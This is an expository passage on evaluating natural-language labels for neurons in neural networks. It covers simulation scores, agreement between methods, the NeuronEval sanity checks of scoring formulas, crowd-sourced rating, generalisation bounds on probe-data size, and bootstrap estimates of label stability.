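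2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, together with the activation on each token, and ask it for a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 is the "explainer" here.
3. Give a language model, the "simulator", only this description and some excerpts, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

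Suppose a neuron's activations on "The horse ate the hay" are 0, 9, 0, 0 and 2. A simulator given the description "horses" might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.98. Given "farm life", it might also predict 10 for "hay", which lowers the correlation to 0.77. The score therefore depends on the description's level of detail, even if a person would accept both descriptions.

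According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) got a description that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the best-scoring descriptions.

Different causes can produce the same low score. The neuron may respond to many unrelated things, or to something people have no word for, as OpenAI points out. The explainer may also have missed a simple pattern, or the simulator may have misapplied a good description. EleutherAI, a research group, has developed other tests, partly because less capable models can score them reliably.

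A neuron's description depends on who or what writes it. Average scores rose with the capability of the explainer, so at least some of the low scores were due to the explainer and not the neuron. In 2023, GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people, but language models have improved so much since then that the gap has probably narrowed.

Scores also improved when the researchers changed the instructions, asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its description based on the neuron's activations on them. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, had noticed that the original descriptions were too broad. The five excerpts show only strong activations, and the counterexamples help show where the neuron stops responding.

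A better explainer can't make up for badly chosen examples. Five excerpts contain 320 of the roughly 3.8 million tokens in the collection. BERT's neuron 221 looked like a "song titles" neuron on Quora questions. If all five excerpts came from a corpus like that, GPT-4, a newer model and a human expert might all agree on that label because they had read the same excerpts.

Disagreements about the level of detail also arise in practice. On Neuronpedia, a website where people can compete with GPT to describe neurons, one user felt that their description was more specific than the top-scoring one, which they called "accurate by overgeneralizing". Another complained that GPT's answer was incorrect but scored more points. These are only isolated comments, but the first resembles the dispute between "bird" and "flying bird". A higher score for one description doesn't necessarily show that the other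 is wrong.

Using GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator can also produce misleadingly high scores. If GPT-4 uses a phrase in an unusual way when writing the description, it may interpret the phrase the same way when making predictions. The description would then score well, even though a person could get a different idea of the neuron from it. A human simulator, or a model from another developer, would better test whether other readers can understand the description.

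### When methods agree

Researchers who study language models often work in the opposite direction. They start with a concept, such as plural nouns, and rank a layer's neurons by how strongly each is associated with it. There is no list of correct answers to check the rankings against. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, therefore judged six methods by how well each agreed with the others:

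- Probeless subtracts a neuron's average activation on all other words from its average on words with the concept.
- The IoU method uses the same score as Network Dissection, but counts words instead of pixels.
- Lasso, Ridge and ElasticNet each train a linear classifier to detect the concept from all the neurons in a layer, and rank the neurons by the size of their weights. Lasso pushes most weights to zero and keeps a few neurons, Ridge spreads the weight over groups of correlated neurons, and ElasticNet combines the two.
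- The Gaussian method models the activations as a bell-shaped distribution and adds neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that helps most.

The group applied these methods to three language models, using labels for parts of speech and other grammatical and semantic categories. For each concept, they took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from each method and measured how much the lists overlapped. They didn't rely on the usual test, which is to train a classifier on the selected neurons and measure its accuracy, because such a classifier still reached 92% accuracy with 100 neurons picked at random.

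These are the results for parts of speech in BERT:

| Method | Average overlap (IoU) with the other methods | Classifier accuracy with its top 30 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.27 | 92% |
| ElasticNet | 0.26 | not reported |
| Lasso | 0.24 | 93% |
| Ridge | 0.18 | 95% |
| IoU | 0.16 | 91% |
| Gaussian | 0.09 | not reported |
| Random selection | 0.02 | 81% |

All six methods agree with one another more than chance would predict. But even Probeless has an average overlap of only 0.27, which means that two lists of equal length share about 42% of their neurons.

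Fan and colleagues report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, but this holds only for certain pairs. Probeless and ElasticNet shared up to 66%, and ElasticNet and Lasso up to 64%. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. Probeless and the IoU method shared at most 30%, although both work directly from the activations.

A method can be right even if it agrees little with others. Ridge agrees with few of the other methods, yet its neurons gave the most accurate classifier. That comparison is somewhat biased in its favour, because Ridge selects neurons by training a classifier. Two methods can also choose different neurons and both be right if the neurons are near-duplicates, like many of the "hallucination neurons" in Gemma.

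High agreement between methods is good evidence that their labels are right only if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two methods each give a neuron the right label 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over 100 wrong labels, a label they agree on is right 99.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every neuron, but the label is right only 60% of the time.

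Agreement between ElasticNet and Lasso is less informative than agreement between Probeless and either of them, because ElasticNet is largely Lasso with an extra term, while Probeless doesn't train a classifier. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could dominate the vote and make a new, different method look bad. They suggest including more varied methods and checking the overlap between each pair, which would reveal a lobby.

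Using a wider variety of methods would not remove the assumptions they all share. All six use the same annotated text, the same layer and the same definition of the concept. If an analyst wants neurons for country names, and nearly all the capitalised words in the text are countries, all six methods may choose neurons that respond to capital letters. They would then agree almost perfectly, and adding a seventh method would not reveal the mistake.

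Agreement between separately trained networks is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran the same inputs through pairs of models and measured how strongly the neurons' activations correlated across the two. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. Untrained networks produced very few matches, so the matches in trained networks are not just a product of searching through many neurons.

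Larger models had more matched neurons, but the number of matches grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, roughly as that total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%. The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. Labels for matched neurons are therefore probably more dependable than most, but they cover a smaller share of the neurons in larger models.

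Finding a matching neuron in another network shows that the neuron's behaviour isn't unique to one network, but it doesn't establish which label is right. Two matched neurons may both respond mainly to flying birds, and a reader still has to decide what to call them. Networks trained on similar data can also learn the same coincidences, so a neuron that responds to one hospital's markings could appear in every model trained on that hospital's X-rays.

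## Which scores can tell a right description from a wrong one?

Readers can all agree on a wrong description, and it will get the highest possible value on some of the most common scores. For example, if a neuron is active only on dogs and cats, raters who see only the images that activate it will accept "animal" as readily as "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues put the evaluations from the 19 studies they reviewed into a common form. They then tested which of 18 scores could detect descriptions they had deliberately spoiled.

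### Two lists and a formula

The common form, called NeuronEval, starts with two lists of equal length. The activation vector, a, holds the neuron's activation on each probe input, and the concept vector, c, holds the probability that the description applies to that input. A formula then turns the two lists into one score.

Evaluations that look unrelated often differ only in the formula and the source of the concept vector. In Network Dissection, annotators supply the vector and the formula is IoU. When a language model predicts activations from a description, its predictions are the vector and the formula is correlation. When raters judge a neuron's top images, the formula is the share of those images that fit the description, so the rest of the vector isn't needed.

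A few evaluations don't fit this form. MILAN's developers, for instance, compared its descriptions with human-written ones. Oikarinen and colleagues distrust this approach because it assumes that each neuron has a single correct description. They doubt this holds for polysemantic neurons or for neurons that respond to visual patterns with no name.

For the simpler scores, the analyst first turns both lists into yes-or-no values. Each input then belongs to one of four groups: "both" (the neuron is active and the description applies), "neuron only", "concept only" or "neither". Using the number of inputs in each group:

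- Recall = both / (both + neuron only). This is the share of active inputs that fit the description.
- Precision = both / (both + concept only). This is the share of inputs fitting the description on which the neuron is active.
- IoU = both / (both + neuron only + concept only).
- F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + neuron only + concept only). This is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either of them is low.
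- Accuracy = (both + neither) / all inputs.

This section defines recall and precision with the description as the prediction, whereas Yan and colleagues swap the two terms. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

Other scores use the graded values in at least one of the lists:

- Correlation = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²), where ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists. It is high when activations are above average on the inputs that fit the description.
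- Cosine similarity = Σaᵢcᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σcᵢ²). This is the same formula without subtracting the averages.
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen active input has a higher concept value than a randomly chosen inactive one. Ties count as half.
- AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. The analyst gradually lowers the concept value needed to count as "fitting", records recall Rᵢ and precision Pᵢ at each step, and adds up (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ.

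### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat, so its correct description is "pet".

| Description | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
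| Pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because it doesn't count the three animals that leave the neuron inactive. Precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same score as "pet", because it doesn't count images that activate the neuron but don't fit the description. Only IoU gives "pet" the highest score without a tie.

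Recall remains popular because it takes little work to measure. Oikarinen and Weng used this kind of evaluation for CLIP-Dissect, asking three raters per neuron how well a description matched the neuron's 10 most activating images. The description "animal" would deserve the top rating for the pets neuron.

### Deleting and doubling the labels

The two sanity checks apply the same idea without needing to know what any concept means. Both start with the correct concept vector for a neuron:

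1. In the missing-labels check, each input that has the concept loses its label with a probability of one half. The result stands for a description that is too specific, like "dog" for the pets neuron.
2. In the extra-labels check, randomly chosen inputs without the concept gain a label until there are about twice as many labels as before. The result stands for a description that is too general, like "animal".

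A sound score should fall in both cases. The group rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1, then measured the share of neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001. They tested neurons in eight settings, including image classifiers, bird-recognition models and two sizes of GPT-2, as well as simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall, on average, more than 90% of the time in both checks, for both the real and the simulated neurons.

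Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 10 images of herons in a collection of 10,000, so the description "heron" scores 1 on every measure. The middle columns of the table show each score after a check deletes five labels or adds ten wrong ones. The last two columns show how often each score fell for the group's real neurons.

| Score | Heron neuron, labels halved | Heron neuron, labels doubled | Real neurons with a lower score, labels halved | Real neurons with a lower score, labels doubled |
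|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Correlation, cosine, AUPRC, IoU and F1 passed, and no other score clearly did. Precision fell for 46% of real neurons when the group randomly deleted half the labels, but this is mostly chance. Such deletion leaves precision unchanged on average, so in any one trial precision is about as likely to rise as to fall.

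Average activation has the same weakness as precision. The group tested the mean activation difference, the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. Halving the labels lowered this score for only 60% of neurons, because the remaining labelled inputs activate the neuron just as strongly. Scores based on averages are still in use. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* judges descriptions of neurons in the penultimate layer by a mean activation rate. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* also reports a mean activation, measured on generated images, but acknowledges that a neuron may be active on many other things and reports a correlation as well.

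Real mistakes usually involve related concepts rather than random labels, so the group repeated the checks on one image classifier, using WordNet's hierarchy to replace a concept with a broader or narrower one. The percentages changed, in some cases a lot. AUC, for example, fell for 52% of neurons with real broader concepts and for 17% with random extra labels. But the same five scores stayed above 90% in both checks.

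### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Accuracy and AUC fail mainly because they give so much weight to inputs unrelated to the neuron or the concept. In the heron example, 9,980 of the 10,000 images neither activate the neuron nor fit the padded description. Accuracy counts these as successes, so it barely falls even though half of the "heron" labels are wrong.

For an ideal neuron whose concept is present in a share γ of the inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled as containing the concept lowers accuracy by γ. The drop is 0.1 when γ is 10%, but only 0.0001 when γ is 0.01%. IoU falls by 0.5 and F1 by a third however rare the concept is, because their formulas leave out inputs that neither activate the neuron nor carry the label.

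The same pattern appears in real neurons. The concepts used for the bird-recognition models were each present in at least 5% of images, and in one of those models the extra-labels check lowered AUC for every neuron. Each ImageNet class covers only 0.1% of the images, and the check lowered AUC for only 30% of the output neurons. Most of Broden's concepts are also rare.

Recall is an exception. It fails the extra-labels check at any frequency because adding labels can never reduce the share of active inputs that have a label.

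### How sampling can spoil a good score

Even correlation fails the extra-labels check if the analyst computes it on the wrong sample. Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons using what Oikarinen and colleagues call top-and-random sampling, in which half the text comes from the neuron's highest activations and half is random. This saves money because a language model has to predict activations for every excerpt, and a purely random sample might contain nothing that activates the neuron.

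The group tested this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs. On this sample, doubling the labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% when they used all the inputs.

In the heron example, the ten wrong labels are scattered over 9,990 images, so a random sample of 25 will include one of them only about 2.5% of the time. In all other samples, the padded description matches the same images as the correct one and gets the same correlation. The simulated neurons gave nearly the same result, with doubled labels lowering the correlation in only 2.7% of cases for a concept present in 0.1% of inputs.

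A high simulation score obtained this way therefore does little to rule out that a description is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found relatively low F1 scores for descriptions with very high simulation scores. Analysts can safely oversample the top activations as long as they give the oversampled inputs less weight when calculating the correlation.

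### Neurons whose concept is known

A score that passes both checks might still rate a wrong concept above the right one when the wrong concept is neither broader nor narrower. To test for this, the group used neurons whose concept is known, such as the output neuron for "goldfish" in an image classifier. They scored every neuron with every concept on a list, more than a million pairs, and measured how consistently the correct pairs outscored the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pair outscored every incorrect one, while random scores would give about 0.

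The paper's summary table gives the number of settings as 8, but its figures are averages over the 10 settings listed in the appendix. The sanity checks on real neurons used 8, which may be where the number came from. The table below also gives the results for two of the 10 settings. One uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other adds 400 broader categories, each with its own neuron.

| Score | Average over 10 settings | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Classes plus 400 broader categories |
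|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine | 0.867 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.814 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

When the list of descriptions contains only the 1,000 classes, almost any score works, because the labels don't overlap and none is too general. Adding the broader categories lowers recall's result from almost perfect to 0.08. A researcher who validates a method only on ordinary output neurons could easily miss this problem.

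Graded scores generally did better than yes-or-no scores. The group attributes this to the activation threshold, which discards information and is hard to set at a level that suits every neuron.

Correlation's overall lead depends on having correct concept labels. In three of the ten settings, the labels came from SigLIP, an image–text model similar to CLIP, and in all three AUPRC beat correlation (0.99 to 0.97, 0.75 to 0.70, and 0.87 to 0.83). This is probably because AUPRC uses only the order of SigLIP's concept values, so it isn't affected if they are all too high or too low. Analysts of hidden neurons often have to rely on a model's labels, so for them the choice between the two scores is closer than the averages suggest.

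The source of the labels can also matter more than the choice between good scores. With the 400 broader categories included, replacing the true labels with labels from SigLIP lowered the result for correlation from 0.94 to 0.70.

### What a passing score leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues say that a reliable score must pass both checks, but that passing them isn't enough. For example, cosine similarity passes both and came second in the test on known neurons, but it depends on the neuron's average activation. Suppose the pets neuron has an activation of 1 on pets and 0 on the other animals. Cosine similarity then gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" 0.71. If every activation rises by 1, "pet" scores 0.89 and "animal" 0.95, so the wrong description gets the higher score. The next layer can cancel out such a constant, so the change needn't affect how the network behaves.

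The group added 1 to every activation of the concept neurons in a bird classifier. According to their table, this lowered cosine's result in the known-concept test from 0.90 to 0.04 and left every other score unchanged. They recommend correlation instead of cosine because correlation subtracts the averages first.

IoU passes the missing-labels check only on average. For the output neurons of a scene classifier, halving the labels lowered IoU for just 57% of neurons. The activation threshold was probably so strict that only four or five images counted as active for each neuron. If five images are active and all five belong to a class of 100 images, the IoU is 5/100, or 0.05. With half the labels removed, it averages about 2.5/52.5, or 0.048, so whether it rises or falls depends mostly on which labels remain. Correlation, which needs no threshold, fell for 99% of the same neurons.

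IoU passes the extra-labels check but can still reward needlessly long formulas. Random extra labels are almost all on inactive inputs, so they lower the IoU. But the search procedure of Mu and Andreas tries over a thousand concepts and keeps whichever raises the score most, even if the improvement is a coincidence.

Another limitation is that most of the neurons whose concepts are known are output neurons, which training explicitly ties to a class or a word. Hidden neurons may respond less cleanly to any one concept. The sanity checks did include hidden neurons from two image classifiers, but nobody knows their correct concepts, so the group used the concept with the highest IoU instead.

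No score can make up for a poor probe dataset, because every score depends only on the two lists. Two descriptions that fit the same probe inputs, like "bird" and "flying bird" when every bird in the dataset is flying, always get the same score. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend scoring a description on different inputs from those used to write it, since a description can fit its own examples by chance.

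Yan and colleagues call the framework a good starting point but say it still lacks rigorous theoretical analysis. An analyst can use the checks to identify a systematically biased score, but not to estimate how much error a small probe dataset might introduce into the score for a particular neuron.

### Asking people about more than the top images

Correlation is expensive to measure with human raters because they must judge every probe image, not just the top ten. Checking one description of one neuron on ImageNet's validation images would cost about $600 with three raters per image. In a follow-up paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 72 cents by having two raters judge each of 90 images.

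They choose the 90 images by importance sampling, which favors images expected to matter more to the correlation, based on the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present. They then divide each image's contribution to the correlation by its probability of selection, which corrects the bias found in top-and-random sampling. This method needs about 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

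Rater error is a serious problem for rare concepts. The group found that paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept is present in 50 of 50,000 images, raters with that error rate would correctly mark about 43 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The group uses Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, one "yes" rating raises the probability to only 6%, and two raise it to 31%. Using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior worked best.

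The 13% may be slightly too high because the group measured it against ImageNet's labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the later conference version of the study, acknowledges that some of these labels are wrong or ambiguous.

They used this procedure to compare five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The average correlations were low:

| Method | How it chooses a label | Average correlation |
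|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | Fits the whole range of activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches words to the top images | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language model that can run its own image experiments | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Searches the dataset's class labels | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model summarises captions of the top images | 0.12 |

A label with a correlation of 0.19 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rater error explains part of this, but the scores were also low when SigLIP, rather than people, supplied the concept labels (0.24 and 0.30 for the best method on the two networks). Some neurons probably respond to several concepts, which no single label can capture.

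The two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers suspect that these methods focus on the highest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific for the rest of the range. They also suspect that the quality of these descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron.

Two of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed the winning method. It uses SigLIP, which also helped to select the images and interpret the ratings, and that could have given it an advantage. But the method still came first on both networks when the group replaced SigLIP's estimates with the same 1% prior for every image, so the choice of prior doesn't explain its lead.

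### Can a scorer succeed without reading the description?

Some problems arise from how the concept vector is produced, which the sanity checks don't test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined the text snippets that Neuronpedia stores for features of GPT-2 small that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a layer's activations. The highest activation tends to be at the centre of a stored snippet, so a language model can do fairly well by predicting a peak in the middle, regardless of the description.

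The researchers compared the stored snippets with passages cut at random points, where the position of the peak gives no clue. For 44 of 49 features, the simulation score was higher on the stored snippets, although these also differed from the random passages in length and content. The features ranked fairly similarly on both (a rank correlation of 0.73), so the position clue may inflate scores without greatly changing which features look best.

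On the randomly cut passages, the scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions between features, so it was evidently using them. The researchers argue that a score should count as evidence only if it beats every rule that ignores the description, and shuffling the descriptions is an easy first check.

Even with a sound formula, scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of each description. It also compared sparse autoencoders of three sizes, and concludes that the pipeline choices account for most of the variation in scores. A small advantage for one labelling method may therefore come from how it was tested.

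*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes testing the whole measuring procedure, not just the formula. Before interpreting a model, the analyst runs nine checks on that combination of model and test prompts. Two are pass-or-fail. One corrupts the labels, much as Oikarinen and colleagues did, and the other compares the results with those from random sets of inputs. If either fails, the analyst should not interpret the model with those prompts. The other seven measure how much the results depend on factors such as the number and length of the prompts, and the analyst reports them as limits on what the results can support. If the model or the prompts change, the analyst runs all nine checks again.

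## How much probe data is enough, and how certain is the winning label?

Whether a probe dataset of 10,000 images is large enough depends on the score. If the vocabulary has 1,000 concepts, an analyst can be 95% confident that sampling error has shifted no concept's accuracy by more than 0.023. For an IoU that depends on only 500 of those images, the limit on sampling error rises to 0.10, more than twice the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04.

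These limits follow from an analogy that Yan and colleagues draw between labelling a neuron and training a model. In supervised learning, people supply the labels, and an algorithm searches a set of possible models for the one that best fits them on the training data. In neuron labelling, the network's activations take the place of those labels, and the analyst searches a list of human concepts for the one that best fits them on the probe data. Either search can overfit, meaning that the winner fits the sample better than it fits new data. Generalisation bounds from learning theory limit how large this difference can be for models, and the same limits apply to concepts.

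### Deriving the bound

Yan and colleagues assume that the vocabulary is finite, that the probe inputs are independent draws from the distribution of interest, and that the score lies between 0 and 1. Let s be a concept's true score over the whole distribution and ŝ its score on n probe inputs. For a score that is an average over inputs, such as accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

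P(|ŝ − s| ≥ r) ≤ 2 exp(−2nr²)

This holds only for a concept the analyst picked in advance. The winning concept was chosen because it had the highest measured score, which may be partly due to luck. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that similar mistakes can occur in interpretability research.

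The correction here is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. With |C| concepts, the chance that any score is off by r or more is therefore at most 2|C| exp(−2nr²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk the analyst will accept, and solving for r gives

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and a 5% risk, ln(40,000) is 10.6, and √(10.6/20,000) is 0.023.

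The concept that wins on the probe data may not be the best one, but it can't be much worse. Suppose "pony" wins although "horse" has the higher true score. If every measured score is within r of the truth, then

s(pony) ≥ ŝ(pony) − r ≥ ŝ(horse) − r ≥ s(horse) − 2r

The middle step holds because "pony" won, and the other two steps each allow for an error of r. So the winner's true accuracy is within 0.046 of the best on the list.

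A longer vocabulary raises r only slightly, because r depends on the logarithm of its size. With 20,000 words, r rises from 0.023 to 0.026. Even with the roughly 15 billion formulas that Mu and Andreas's operators allow, r is 0.037.

### Why IoU and rare concepts need more data

IoU is the accuracy on only those inputs where the neuron is active or the concept is present. Whether there is enough probe data therefore depends on the number of these inputs, not the size of the whole dataset.

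| Inputs that count towards the score | Largest error, with 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.10 |
| 3,300 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 |

With 500 images in the union, the guarantee allows a concept with a measured IoU of 0.05 to have a true IoU anywhere from 0 to 0.15. If 5% of the probe images belong to the union, the analyst needs about 66,000 probe images to reduce the error to 0.04.

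The bound is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst-case true score, 0.5. If the true IoU is 0.04, the typical error for one concept with 500 images in its union is √(0.04 × 0.96/500), or about 0.009. But after a correction for 1,000 concepts, the error limit is still roughly 0.04, as large as the IoU itself.

Network Dissection counts pixels, which far outnumber the images in a dataset, but the extra pixels don't help much because neighbouring ones usually show the same thing and are not independent draws. The method also calculates the activation threshold from the probe images, whereas the bound treats the neuron's active and inactive inputs as fixed in advance.

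Rare concepts are hardest for scores that depend on the number of examples of the concept. Suppose a concept appears in 0.1% of images, so that 10,000 images contain 10 examples. Recall, which Yan and colleagues define as the share of concept images on which the neuron is active, uses only those 10, so its error can be as large as 0.73. Reducing the error to 0.023 would take ten million images. AUC has a similar problem because it also relies on the 10 examples.

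For rare concepts, the guarantee on accuracy is uninformative, even though every image counts toward the score. If a neuron is active on 0.5% of images and a concept covers 0.1%, accuracy is 0.996 when the neuron detects every example of the concept and 0.994 when it detects none. An error of 0.023 is more than ten times that difference. Accuracy has the tightest bound but also failed the sanity checks, so fast convergence is a poor reason to choose a score.

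Yan and colleagues tested the theory with simulated neurons and concepts. For a fairly common concept, accuracy converged fastest, followed by AUC, then by IoU, recall and precision (here, the share of active inputs that show the concept) at about the same rate. For a rare concept, AUC and recall did much worse than IoU and precision. IoU and precision can also use the inputs that activate the neuron, however rare the concept is.

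In another simulation, each neuron was active on 5% of inputs and had 1,000 candidate concepts, with frequencies between 0.01% and 10%. The researchers ran it 1,000 times and measured how far the chosen concept's true score fell below the best one. This gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

The theory gives no simple formula for scores that use graded activations, such as correlation. In simulations, these scores also converged at a rate of about 1/√n, and most did the same for the output neurons of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images. AUC converged faster than expected on the ImageNet images, possibly because output neurons separate their own class from the others unusually well.

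The simulations test the mathematics under its own assumptions, so they provide little evidence about how far real probe data depart from those assumptions. Yan and colleagues also labelled hidden ResNet-50 neurons using between 100 and 50,000 images and judged that the labels improved with more data. The labels for one neuron included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage". This is encouraging, but there are few examples and they were judged by eye.

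### Redrawing the probe data

The bound applies to all neurons alike, but some labels are much safer than others because no rival comes close. To measure this for a particular neuron, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that treats the sample as a stand-in for the whole distribution:

1. Draw 10,000 images at random from the 10,000 probe images, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some images appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
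2. Run the labelling method on this new dataset and record the winning concept as one vote.
3. Repeat this K times and count the votes.
4. Starting with the most popular concept, add concepts to a set until together they have at least t votes.

The method, called Bootstrap Explanation, works with any labelling procedure and outputs a set of labels. With K = 100 and t = 95, a neuron whose votes split 60 for "bed", 36 for "curtain" and 4 for "sofa" gets the set {bed, curtain}.

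On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Network Dissection's labels were more stable and concrete, while CLIP-Dissect's were more diverse and abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". CLIP-Dissect sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for neuron 89. Words like "fostering" presumably came from a different concept list, so the vocabulary probably explains some of the contrast. In further examples, both methods used Broden's images and concepts.

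They also compared the methods on a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and a ViT, a transformer for images.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection: average votes for the top label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect: average votes for the top label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of votes | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
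| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of votes | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses each concept's location in the image. That may be right for ResNet-50, but the method's stability evidently depends on the network. On ConvNeXt, its top label received only 28% of the votes on average, about half the share that CLIP-Dissect's top label received.

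There is no established standard for how much stability is enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) applies the same kind of test to circuits, sets of connections that seem to carry out a particular task in a language model. Over 100 redraws, pairs of circuits for the same task had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.561. The paper tentatively proposes 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

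For a neuron with one label, the overlap between two redraws is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. The chance of a match can't exceed the top label's share of the votes. Of the six combinations in the table, only Network Dissection on the ViT would meet this standard on average. The standard was meant for circuits, which have many more parts that can change, so a single label should arguably have to meet a stricter one.

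The test is fast enough to run routinely because the analyst computes the activations once and reuses them. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 redraws added about 30% to the running time with Broden's 1,198 concepts and more than doubled it with 20,000 words.

### What a share of the votes means

All the redraws come from the same 10,000 images, so any chance imbalance in that sample affects all of them. Winning 95 votes out of 100 therefore doesn't mean the label is 95% certain to win on new data.

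Suppose "bed" and "curtain" have the same true IoU. On fresh datasets, each would beat the other half the time. In the analyst's one dataset, though, "bed" may lead by chance, and the redraws vary around that lead instead of around zero. If z is the lead in standard errors, the share of votes for "bed" is about Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Across datasets, z also follows a standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. One of these two equally good labels will therefore get more than 95% of the votes in one dataset out of ten.

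Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved more generally that when true values are tied or nearly tied, the ordinary bootstrap can misjudge how much a ranking would vary, and that larger samples don't fix this. Near-ties are a realistic worry for neurons. In the experiment with two photo collections, one neuron scored almost the same for "bed" and "curtain".

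Their remedy is to make each redraw much smaller than the original dataset. If the analyst draws 500 of the 10,000 images each time, chance in the original sample has a small effect compared with the variation between redraws. For the tied labels, the share of votes for "bed" would then fall between 33% and 67% in 95% of datasets. The drawbacks are that 500 images may contain no examples of a rare concept and that the analyst has to choose the size by experiment.

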